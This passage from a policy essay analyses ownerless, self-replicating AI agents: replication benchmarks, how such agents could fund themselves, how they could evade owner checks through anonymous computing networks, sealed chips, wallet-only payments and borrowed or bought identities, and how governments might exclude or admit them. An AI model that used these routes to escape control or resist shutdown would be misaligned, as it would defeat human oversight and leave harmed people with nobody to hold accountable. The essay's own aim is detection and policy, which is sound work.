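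AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later figures for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The strongest models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI cautions that the tasks are simpler than their real-world equivalents. We also can't tell from an average over 11 evaluations whether any model passed the identity check.

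These results are more than a year old, so current models can probably do more. A sign-up form that asks for an email address, a phone code and a valid payment would be a weak test of whether an agent has an owner. Requiring an identity document might stop more agents, at least until they can fake one or pay somebody to lend them one.

The number of sellers that would have to check depends on the size of the model. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes an AI system that finds an outside cloud provider and runs there. He argues that nobody could unplug it, because either it would be paying for the service or the people paying wouldn't know it was there. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely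 soon, since the strongest current models need massive data centres and very little infrastructure could host them.

If Thickstun is right, a few dozen companies could keep the most capable models from running themselves on rented machines. But an agent can also buy access to a strong model that another company hosts, so that company would have to check for an owner too. Agents with smaller models can run in far more places. Palisade Research's replicating agents installed a model with 27 billion parameters, which fits on a single server.

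### Computing networks that don't ask for a name

An agent that a cloud provider turned away could try a decentralised computing network. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes these networks as marketplaces where anyone, from a data centre to a person with spare hardware at home, can rent out computing power for cryptocurrency. No company approves customers, so an agent needs only a funded wallet. It can move to another machine if its current one becomes expensive or unavailable.

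Some of these networks run programs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that the machine's owner can't see into. This protects customers' private data, but it also hides an agent's program and wallet keys from the owner. The owner, who would otherwise be well placed to notice an agent that brought its own model, can see only that a customer is paying and the processor is busy.

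The seal also keeps out the agent's former principal. Hu and Fangting point out that an agent can create its keys inside the sealed part of the chip, so that nobody, including the person who deployed it, can extract them. If that person died, their heirs couldn't stop the agent by emptying its wallet.

In principle, the same technology could help a checkpoint. A trusted execution environment can prove to outsiders which program it is running, so a network could accept only programs that come with an owner binding. But the people renting out machines would have to agree to this, and they would lose customers to any network without the requirement.

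### Payments that carry a person's authorisation

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closer to an owner binding than anything else in use for agent payments. It attaches signed records called mandates to a purchase as evidence that a person authorised it. In the original design, described in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an "intent mandate" recorded the user's instructions and a "cart mandate" approved a particular purchase. The mandates were often signed with credentials that tied them to the user's identity. If the user had approved a task in advance, the agent could produce the cart mandate itself, provided the purchase met the user's conditions exactly.

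Google has since renamed and restructured the mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, describes a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, each of which can be open or closed. A user who is present approves both closed mandates directly, while one who wants the agent to shop later authorises it through open mandates before leaving. The format lets the holder show a seller only some of what the user signed.

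The catering firm's manager could use the second arrangement to buy the mixer. She would sign open mandates allowing one mixer for up to $1,200 and go home, and the agent could order it at two in the morning when the price dropped. The seller would receive evidence that somebody had agreed to the purchase. An ownerless agent that had never had a principal couldn't produce such evidence without a false binding. Qu and colleagues cite AP2 as an example of how machines could pay without human involvement, but the human is absent only at the moment of purchase.

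The strength of the evidence depends on who signed. According to *Beyond the Mandate*, the signature can come from the user's own credential or from a key held by a trusted agent provider, the company whose product the customer uses. A provider's signature shows the seller that the company vouches for the agent, much as its signature on a web request would. The seller must rely on the company's records to establish whether a living customer is behind the order.

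An abandoned agent could also pass the check. If its manager signed an open mandate on Monday and died on Tuesday, an order on Wednesday would look properly authorised. Sellers could limit this by rejecting mandates older than, say, 30 days, but this would interrupt customers who want an agent to reorder supplies all year.

Checking mandates works only if sellers require them. An ownerless agent can still pay a shop that accepts AP2 but also takes cryptocurrency without a mandate.

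### Payments that show only a wallet

x402 is a payment protocol with no equivalent of a mandate. It takes its name from an old web code, 402, meaning "Payment Required". A purchase works as follows:

1. An agent asks a website for something that costs money, such as a data feed.
2. The website replies with the code and its price.
3. The agent signs a payment from its wallet, usually in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar.
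4. A company called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

The seller sees that the wallet's key signed the payment. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, point out that nothing on the blockchain shows who controls the wallet. The seller is paid in advance, so it has little commercial reason to find out.

An ownerless agent could therefore use x402 as easily as any other agent, but it would find less to buy than the headline figures suggest. Ling and colleagues studied payments on Base, a blockchain run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, over 280 days to June 2026. Coinbase's catalogue advertised 25,163 services there, but they listed only 811 payment addresses between them. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites hosting the services, 474 responded with a working request for payment.

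They also found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. To work out how much of this was real trade, they checked whether money left the group of linked wallets that sent it. Ordinary signs of fake trading didn't help, because an honest agent also pays the same small amount at regular intervals all day. A shared source of money didn't prove a shared owner either, because a company that provides wallets may fund thousands of customers' agents from one account.

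At least 54% of the value went from a wallet to itself or circulated within a closed group. At most $20.3 million could have been independent trade, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name. Over 280 days, those amounts average about $72,000 and $671 a day. The higher amount would support about 100 agents that each needed to earn $700 a day, but the lower would not support even one. These figures exclude payments on a second blockchain, Solana, which the researchers could count only roughly.

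An x402 facilitator could check for an owner by demanding a binding before it submits a payment, and one facilitator handles most of the traffic on each blockchain. But the system is open to new facilitators, so a refused agent could look for another. The company that issues USDC could also freeze an agent's wallet. Hu and Fangting expect that when nobody can switch an agent off, control will shift to measures like this, with issuers freezing funds and websites no longer listing the agent. However, freezing works against ownerless agents only after someone has identified their wallets.

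### A register that agents could join by themselves

A seller could learn more about a wallet by checking ERC-8004, a set of public registers on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The registers hold an agent's identity, feedback from others who have dealt with it, and results of independent checks on its work. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), x402 helps an agent pay, while ERC-8004 helps its counterparty decide whether to trust it.

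The identity is a digital token. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), each agent gets a number in order of registration, and the token can pass from one wallet to another. Either a person or an agent can control the wallet that holds it, so an ownerless agent could register itself and show sellers a genuine entry. Under the *SAGA* design described earlier, only a user can register an agent, which connects the record to a person.

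Because the token is transferable, an agent could also buy an established identity along with its good reviews. A seller reading those reviews would have no reason to suspect that a different agent now held the identity.

The size of the register is a poor measure of how many agents have someone responsible for them. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 identities on 3 August 2026. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites research that found many of the registrations were placeholders rather than working agents. It argues that an identity should also link the agent's operator, its software version, what its wallet may spend and which tasks it may do. An entry with a verified operator would come close to an owner binding. A checkpoint that accepted an entry without a verified operator would admit any ownerless agent that had registered itself.

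### Earning money and the case of Spore.fun

An agent also has to be paid, and some kinds of work require an identity. Freelance websites and advertising networks usually pay into a bank account or card in a person's name, so the bank's identity check on the account holder covers the worker too. An agent without a bank account would need a person to collect its wages, and that person could be found.

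Selling through x402 avoids this, but few sellers earn much. Of the 811 payment addresses in the Base catalogue, 624 had received at least one payment. Their median lifetime income was $3.96, and only 249 had earned $10 or more.

Donations and speculation have been more lucrative. Hu and Rong report that the chatbot Truth Terminal obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. A cryptocurrency associated with it later peaked at a valuation of $1 billion. The chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, was publicly known, but neither kind of income requires the recipient to have an owner.

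Spore.fun, an experiment begun in December 2024, tested whether agents could live on such income. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, a decentralised computing network, gave each agent a wallet, an account on the social network X and its own cryptocurrency. The agent promoted the currency on X and used the proceeds to buy computing power from Phala. If the currency's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent that failed to reach the target within a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to delete itself.

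Hu and Rong followed the experiment through four months of posts on X, blockchain records and interviews with two of the developers. The agents reproduced as designed. The original agent had two children, and later generations had six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running, and its wallet held $114,072.

The agents' income depended on a brief craze for new cryptocurrencies. The craze also attracted professional traders, who used software to buy up each new currency the moment it launched. This left little for the ordinary buyers on whom a new agent depended, and the earliest launches failed. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice in response, so the agents needed human help to survive.

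None of the agents was ownerless, since the developers kept a switch that could stop any of them. The agents also relied on X, which limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from accounts that post through its programming interface. X could therefore have cut off their publicity without affecting their computing power or money.

Spore.fun shows that an agent can earn enough to fund offspring when people are eager to buy what it sells, and that its line can shrink to a single agent within months. It is weak evidence about agents doing ordinary work. But one profitable period can fund an agent for years. If the surviving agent had cost only $1 an hour to run, the rate MiniMax quotes for its model, $114,072 would have lasted about 13 years without further income.

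### How higher prices would slow replication

Even if an ownerless agent can always find a seller, checks may make its purchases more expensive. Sellers that ask no questions can charge more, and a refused agent wastes time and money looking for them. The effect on its growth can be worked out from a simple budget. Let c be what the agent spends a day, r what it earns a day, and p the extra share it pays because it has no binding. If it has to save 30 days of costs before it can launch a copy, the time it needs in days is

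T = 30c(1 + p) / (r − c(1 + p)).

A hypothetical agent that costs $500 a day to run and earns $700 saves $200 a day. If it needs $15,000 to launch a copy, it can do so after 75 days. If being unbound raises its costs by 30%, it spends $650 a day, saves only $50, and needs $19,500, which takes 390 days to save. If its costs rise by 40%, it spends everything it earns and can never launch a copy.

The table's second agent is much smaller. It costs $24 a day to run and earns $28.57, based on the real prices that Qu and colleagues cite for MiniMax's model and the blog-writing agent. The table also shows how many agents there would be after a year, starting from one, if every copy earned as much as the original and nobody removed any.

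| Extra cost of being unbound | $500-a-day agent: days to a copy | Agents after a year | $24-a-day agent: days to a copy | Agents after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 16 | 158 | 4 |
| 10% | 110 | 8 | 365 | 2 |
| 20% | 180 | 4 | Never | 1 |
| 30% | 390 | 1 | Never | 1 |
| 40% | Never | 1 | Never | 1 |

Growth stops when p reaches r/c − 1, which is 40% for the larger agent and 19% for the smaller. A checkpoint can slow replication even if it catches no agents, and it most affects agents with low profit margins. It also makes it easier to stop growth by removing copies, because with a 30% surcharge the larger agent's copies would have to last more than a year on average for their number to grow.

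An agent that stops growing can still keep running. With a 20% surcharge, the smaller agent would lose 23 cents a day, and savings of $720 would cover that loss for more than eight years.

The smaller agent's figures are rough, and its profit is only $4.57 a day, so small costs left out of MiniMax's price would eliminate that profit. There is also no measured value for p. An agent that could buy everything it needed with cryptocurrency at the normal price would have a p of zero.

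Falling prices would weaken the surcharge's effect. Qu and colleagues note that running a model is rapidly becoming cheaper. If the larger agent's costs halved to $250 and its income stayed at $700, the surcharge would have to reach 180% to stop it from replicating. Its income might also fall, because competitors would have the same cheap models and its own copies would compete for the same customers.

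### Stolen computers, cash-like tokens and sellers abroad

A surcharge has no effect on an agent that doesn't pay for its computing power. The operator whose agent sent its instructions to Symantec's decoy was looking for other people's models to run the agent on, and agents that spread to household devices would also have free hardware. An agent that stole all its computing power would still need money for anything it couldn't steal, but its costs in the budget would be close to zero. Strict checks might encourage theft by making honest purchases more expensive.

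Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet on the blockchain itself. The issuer of USDC can freeze its own token, but Bitcoin has no issuer that could do the same. An agent that kept its savings in Bitcoin would be exposed only when it exchanged them for something else. It might not need to, because some sellers accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues give the example of OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one account. A model company that sold through such a service might see the service as its customer and never learn which agent had sent the request.

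An agent can also buy from a country with looser rules, since a server abroad works as well as one nearby. The November rule suggests one way to reach foreign sellers, because it attaches conditions to American chips wherever they are. Jones Day notes that the rule applies even when the chips make up only a small part of a foreign-made product. A government could in principle require every data centre with those chips to identify its customers, even the smallest ones. It would then need a way to check thousands of providers abroad, including people who rent out a single machine through a decentralised network.

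In the invented population, 60 of the 100 daily ownerless sessions came from abandoned agents with valid bindings, and many of these agents would still be using accounts their former owners opened. Suppose 15 of the other 40 sessions ran on stolen computers, 10 on decentralised networks and 15 on ordinary rented servers. If every ordinary provider checked new customers, the checks would affect only the 15 sessions on rented servers, and some of those agents would move to a decentralised network.

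Providers could reach more of the abandoned agents by asking existing customers to confirm their accounts regularly. If each of the 60 abandoned sessions depended on an account that its former owner had to confirm, and again assuming that agents run for a year after abandonment, yearly confirmation would expose about 30 of the sessions running on a typical day. Confirmation every 90 days would expose about 53. Sellers' checks could then reach up to 68 of the 100 sessions, including the 15 on ordinary servers.

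## Choosing between shutting ownerless agents out and admitting them

A seller that discovers a customer is an ownerless agent still has to decide whether to serve it. It could turn away all such agents (exclusion) or serve those that identify themselves and obey the law (admission). Governments will probably have to make this choice, because an agent that one seller refuses can go to another. Their choice will also affect detection, because how agents are treated at a checkpoint will influence what they and their owners present there.

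### Exclusion through companies that humans own

In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose a way to shut ownerless agents out. They think the law should eventually require agents to operate in public only through an A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. An A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. A national register would list its owners and public keys, so a seller could check a credential in a fraction of a second. The owners would have to disclose who they are, although many US states let the owners of a limited liability company keep their names off public records.

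The A-corp plan goes further than labelling agents, which would let a seller ignore a missing label without consequence. An agent without a company's certificate couldn't make a contract or spend money in that company's name, because the law wouldn't treat the agent's actions as the company's. A certificate would also let a victim trace the agent to a company with property that a court could seize. Businesses would have a duty to check agents' credentials, much as banks must check their customers, and those that didn't might share liability for the harm.

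Suppose a company rents a server to an unregistered agent without asking for a credential, and the agent uses the server to cheat a pensioner out of $20,000. If agents only had to carry labels, the pensioner might have nobody to sue. With shared liability, she could sue the company.

Arbel and his co-authors doubt that businesses would check enough agents voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check anything, and a dishonest agent can lie. Some sellers prefer anonymous customers or would rather not know who is buying. Ownerless agents would seek out these sellers, so a voluntary scheme would be least effective against them.

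The best argument for exclusion is that it can work without anyone finding the agent. An escaped copy of a model needs computing power to act, and Arbel and his co-authors compare model files that nobody runs to DNA in a test tube. Sellers have a reason to refuse an unregistered copy, because courts will enforce a contract with an A-corp but not one with the copy. If enough sellers refused, the copy would run out of resources.

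The plan would also make escaping less worthwhile, because an agent inside an A-corp could lawfully build up assets and use them to pursue its goals. However, Arbel and his co-authors acknowledge that a human owner might take the money out of the company.

They expect most sellers not to learn the owner's name, just as a shop that accepts a credit card relies on the bank to know the customer. They also suggest a lighter version covering only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Under that version, an ownerless agent could still rent servers unless cloud computing counted as critical infrastructure.

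Even the full version would miss many abandoned agents, because a company continues to exist after its owner dies and its certificate would stay valid. The register would list the dead owner until somebody recorded a new one. The plan would therefore have to require regular renewal by a living person, as an owner binding does.

### Admission with an identity but no owner

Dean Ball argues for admitting ownerless agents in *On the Loose*, a September 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional. He expects them to pay for their computing power by working, and some to turn to crime. Freelance work might earn them barely enough to keep running, because so many agents would compete for it. They could earn more from crime, for example by searching public data for secrets that people would pay to keep hidden. He thinks a law barring all ownerless agents from honest work would push more of them towards crime.

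Ball therefore proposes two kinds of record. An agent that belongs to someone would carry a record linking it to that person, often because the law required it. An ownerless agent would carry a permanent identifier, much as an American keeps one Social Security number for life. Agents that obeyed the law could trade, while criminal ones would go on a blacklist and lose access to their assets.

By default, Ball wouldn't let even law-abiding ownerless agents buy property or operate physical machinery, because he doesn't want them to buy the houses on his street and bulldoze them. People could still post anonymously on social media, but nobody could anonymously rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic DNA.

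Admitting an agent gives it a reason to make itself visible and something to lose. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) excerpts an article about giving capital to such agents, which quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari asking how anyone could hold an agent accountable when it has neither money to lose nor a body to imprison. Ball's agents, however, would have money that somebody could freeze. Arbel and his co-authors add that penalties can influence any system that needs resources to reach its goals, even if it feels no fear.

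A penalty still won't compensate a victim if the agent has too little money. An agent with $720 in savings couldn't repay the pensioner's $20,000, and no owner would be there to pay the rest. A-corps share part of this problem, because their owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts can sometimes make the owners of an underfunded company pay, and Arbel and his co-authors would consider extending that power if limited liability proved too generous.

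### The comparison with drug prohibition

Ball compares a ban on ownerless agents to the War on Drugs, which he says worsened the production, trafficking and use of drugs. The comparison is apt in that a ban doesn't remove the need for money. An ownerless agent that couldn't sell its work would still have bills, and it might steal to pay them.

The comparison with drug bans is weaker on demand. People addicted to a drug may keep buying it after a ban because nothing legal replaces it. Someone who wants a blog post or a data feed can buy the same thing from an agent with an owner, so ownerless agents would have few loyal customers. An ownerless agent could also become lawful by finding a person willing to own it, whereas heroin stays illegal whoever holds it. Finally, an agent stops running if it can't buy or steal computing power, while a dealer who loses their income still has to make a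 living.

Exclusion would increase crime if it pushed more lawful agents into crime than the number of criminal agents it stopped. Suppose that under admission, 90 of the 100 daily ownerless sessions in the invented population would be lawful and 10 criminal. If exclusion stopped five of the criminal sessions, crime would fall only if fewer than five of the 90 lawful ones, or one in 18, turned criminal. If the split were 50 lawful and 50 criminal, and exclusion again stopped half the criminal sessions, crime would fall if fewer than 25 of the 50 lawful ones turned criminal.

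Nobody knows the real split, and Ball says he is highly uncertain about it. The calculation also ignores growth. Exclusion would slow replication by raising agents' costs, as in the earlier budget, so admission could lead to more total crime even if a smaller share of agents were criminal.

### Whether ownerless agents are inevitable

Ball also thinks ownerless agents are inevitable. He reasons that the abilities that make agents useful also help them support themselves, and that nobody can make every AI company in the world build well-behaved models. He has met people, some of them wealthy, who told him they plan to release swarms of ownerless agents on purpose. This is his strongest evidence, because only one of these people has to succeed for such agents to exist.

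A reader who replied to the essay called it outrageous that people at AI companies keep describing the danger as inevitable. The reply challenges Ball's assumption that nobody could have made the companies stop, though it doesn't show that his prediction is wrong. Qu and colleagues, whose definition of self-sovereign agents Ball uses, are more cautious than he is. They describe such agents as an emerging prospect and analyse the remaining technical barriers.

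Even if Ball is right that some ownerless agents will exist, it doesn't follow that governments should admit them. Counterfeit money will probably always exist too, but shops still refuse it. Governments need to know how many ownerless agents there would be under each policy and how long they would last. Ball accepts that there could be few of them if independence is unprofitable, and exclusion is meant to make it so.

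### How each policy changes the warning sign

Shutting ownerless agents out gives them more to gain from hiding, though a missing owner binding remains the warning sign. The larger agent in the earlier budget made $200 a day in profit. If sellers would otherwise refuse it entirely, it could pay someone up to $200 a day to lend it their name. That is far more than the rewards that made it worthwhile to control other people's accounts on Idena. Limited liability could make names cheaper to borrow, because someone who agreed to own an A-corp on paper would normally risk only the money they had put into it.

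If ownerless agents are admitted, lacking an owner is no longer suspicious. An ownerless agent could present its own identifier and proceed, so a checkpoint would look for agents that presented no identity. But admission gives people a reason to claim that their agents have no owner. Someone like the person behind crabby-rathbun could register an agent as independent, enjoy the benefits and leave its victims with nobody to sue.

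The table shows how this might look in the invented population of 1,000,000 daily sessions. The shares are all invented too, including the 0.1% of owned sessions that present no record under either policy and the further 0.1% that falsely claim to be ownerless under admission.

| What the session presents | Exclusion | Admission |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownerless, with a false owner binding** | 80 | 10 |
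| **Ownerless, with its own identity** | 0 | 70 |
| **Ownerless, with no record** | 20 | 20 |
| **Owned, with no record** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Owned, but registered as ownerless** | 0 | 1,000 |

Under either policy, a search for missing records finds at most 20 ownerless sessions, and one flag in 51 is correct. Under exclusion, the other 80 are hidden among nearly a million bound sessions, about one in every 12,500. Under admission, 70 of them appear on a public register and can be found without a search. But 1,000 owned sessions also register as ownerless, so only about one in 15 of the sessions registered that way is actually ownerless.

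A registrar would struggle to remove the false claims because it can confirm that a named person exists, but not that an agent has no owner. It could follow the agent's money to find an owner who takes a share of the profits, but this wouldn't expose somebody who ran the agent for amusement or out of spite.

Admission also changes what investigators look for. If ownerless agents may trade, a government needs to find only the ones that break the law, so evidence of behaviour matters more than evidence about owners. The blacklist then has to prevent an offender from returning under a new identity. Ball suggests two ways to assign identities, and an agent might get around either:

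- **One identity for each agent.** The blacklist affects only the offender, but the offender could create a copy and register it as a new agent.
- **One identity for each model.** If enough independent agents running on one model committed crimes, every independent agent using that model would lose access. This would punish agents that had done nothing, and an offender might switch to another model.

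Ball expects AI systems to do most AI research within a few years, and he thinks the threat of collective punishment would encourage them to make their successors well behaved. No evidence yet shows that they would respond this way.

An identity would be harder to discard if it were linked to property. In the A-corp plan, the company owns the assets, so an agent that abandoned the company would lose them. An admission scheme could have a similar effect by requiring a deposit. If an agent could steal $5,000 before anyone blacklisted it, the deposit would have to exceed $5,000 to make theft unprofitable. That would shut out an honest agent with only $720.

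### Acting on an agent once somebody has found it

Without an employer to reassign an agent or switch it off, stopping it may take several parties.

| Measure | Who can take it | What could keep the agent running |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancel its credential or blacklist its identity** | The issuer or registrar | Sellers that don't check |
| **Refuse service or close its account** | A website, cloud provider or model company | Another seller |
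| **Freeze its money** | A bank, or the issuer of a token such as USDC | Bitcoin, or stolen computing power |
| **Remove its software** | The owner of the machine | Copies on other machines |
| **Disable the model it uses** | The company that runs the model | A model the agent runs itself |

If a cloud provider closes an ownerless agent's account while the agent still has money, the agent may rent another server the same day. Freezing the money first would leave the agent running only until its prepaid time ended, unless it could earn or steal more. Investigators could use that time to find its other accounts.

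Freezing an agent's account may also reveal whether the agent has an owner. Someone who runs the agent for profit has a reason to claim the money, and has to identify themselves to do so. If nobody responds, the agent may be ownerless, though a criminal owner might also stay silent.

But a court or bank would need evidence of harm as well as a missing record to justify a freeze. In the table, acting on missing records alone would affect 50 owned sessions for every ownerless one.

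### Agents that nobody can stop alone

There may be agents that no single party, including their makers, has the practical power to end. Hu and Rong (2026) call such agents sovereign in *Sovereign Agents*. The term doesn't imply intelligence or rights. A simple program can be sovereign, while a very capable agent on an ordinary cloud server isn't, because the cloud provider can shut it down.

They divide the technology behind such an agent into six layers and ask who could intervene at each:

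1. **Cables.** The companies that own them carry encrypted traffic and can't tell which of it belongs to the agent.
2. **Internet connections.** Providers send data to an address without reading it.
3. **The blockchain.** A computer that refused to confirm a valid transaction would break the rules and could lose money.
4. **The computing network.** It has no company that could turn the agent away.
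5. **The sealed part of the chip.** Even the manufacturer has no way in from a distance.
6. **The agent.** It holds its own keys, and a court can't sue or imprison it.

A court order normally goes to somebody who can carry it out. With an ownerless agent, each party could switch off its own equipment, but none could single out the agent, which might restart elsewhere. The person who wrote and launched it may have no more power over it than anyone else.

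Hu and Rong treat Spore.fun as close to the extreme case, in which even the developers can't stop the agents or read their keys. Yet their earlier study reported that the developers kept a switch, so Spore.fun is better evidence of what such a system is designed to do than of its makers having lost control. Truth Terminal was easier to influence, because X could have closed the account it depended on for attention. Hu and Rong's third case, Freysa AI, controlled only a pool of prize money. People could get the money only by persuading the agent to release it, so nobody could overrule its decisions.

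Hu and Rong note that sovereign agents still depend on markets for their income and on other people's hardware, and that many parties acting together might stop an agent that no single party could. A government could press token issuers to freeze the agent's funds and exchanges to refuse its currency. These measures would take longer to work if the agent had savings in Bitcoin.

Neither policy can do much more against an agent that is already sovereign than tell everyone to stop dealing with it. Exclusion would do this immediately, while admission would wait until the agent broke the law. Admission could have one advantage if it required registered agents to keep their money where an issuer could freeze it. Hu and Rong's analysis suggests that rules should apply before release, when the person launching an agent can still decide whether to include a way to stop it.

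### Laws and bills of 2026

Bills proposed in the US Congress in 2026 mostly assume that somebody is in charge of an agent. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a dangerous model. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the act would apply to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. One possible trigger is a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, which could give the government a chance to act before a copy escaped. After an escape, the company could switch off its own servers but not a copy running on someone else's.

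The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 3 September would act earlier still. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that it would ban AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and that individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill conflicts with Ball's view that no regulation could prevent ownerless agents. But because it would punish the people who build and deploy such systems, it wouldn't help a seller decide what to do about an agent whose maker nobody could identify.

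The Stop Rogue AI Act deals more directly with detection. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes it as a bipartisan bill for national standards to identify, monitor and shut down potentially dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* adds that NIST would write the standards. These standards would help most inside organisations that control their own computers, where detection is already easiest.

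Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would favour agents with owners. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers to provide an interface for agents that a user has expressly authorised. The authorisation would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). Platforms could not unreasonably block these agents, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes Warner's plan for a federal registry of trusted agents.

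An ownerless agent couldn't qualify, because no user would have authorised it. The draft would therefore give agents with owners a privilege without banning ownerless ones. It could also improve detection, because developers who now hide their agents to avoid being blocked would have a reason to register them. Warner released the draft on 29 June for comment, before introducing a bill.

Other proposals concern whether an agent could be a legal person. Marginal Revolution reports that a handful of US states have introduced bills to rule this out, while President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed letting agents own, manage and bear responsibility for corporations. Milei's proposal goes beyond the A-corp plan, which requires human owners, and beyond Ball's essay, which proposes giving agents identities without necessarily making them legal persons. Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants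 to let AI set up and run an entire business*, describes a state plan under which a business would need only one human. If that person had to answer for the business, the plan would resemble an A-corp. If they only had to sign a form, it would create a market in which people are paid to lend their names.

In *'Bermuda Declaration on Sovereign Agents' Introduced at Maryland Blockchain Week* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), the lawyer Bourn Collier announces a petition for the agents themselves, which he wrote with help from Anthropic's Claude. In its first eight articles, agents claim legal standing, property and ownership of their own output, and in the other four they accept duties such as answering for subordinate agents. The declaration has no legal force. It covers only agents with exclusive control of something such as a private key, and seven agents had endorsed it on a test network by July.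 An endorsement can show that software used a particular key, but it can't show that no person has a copy of that key.
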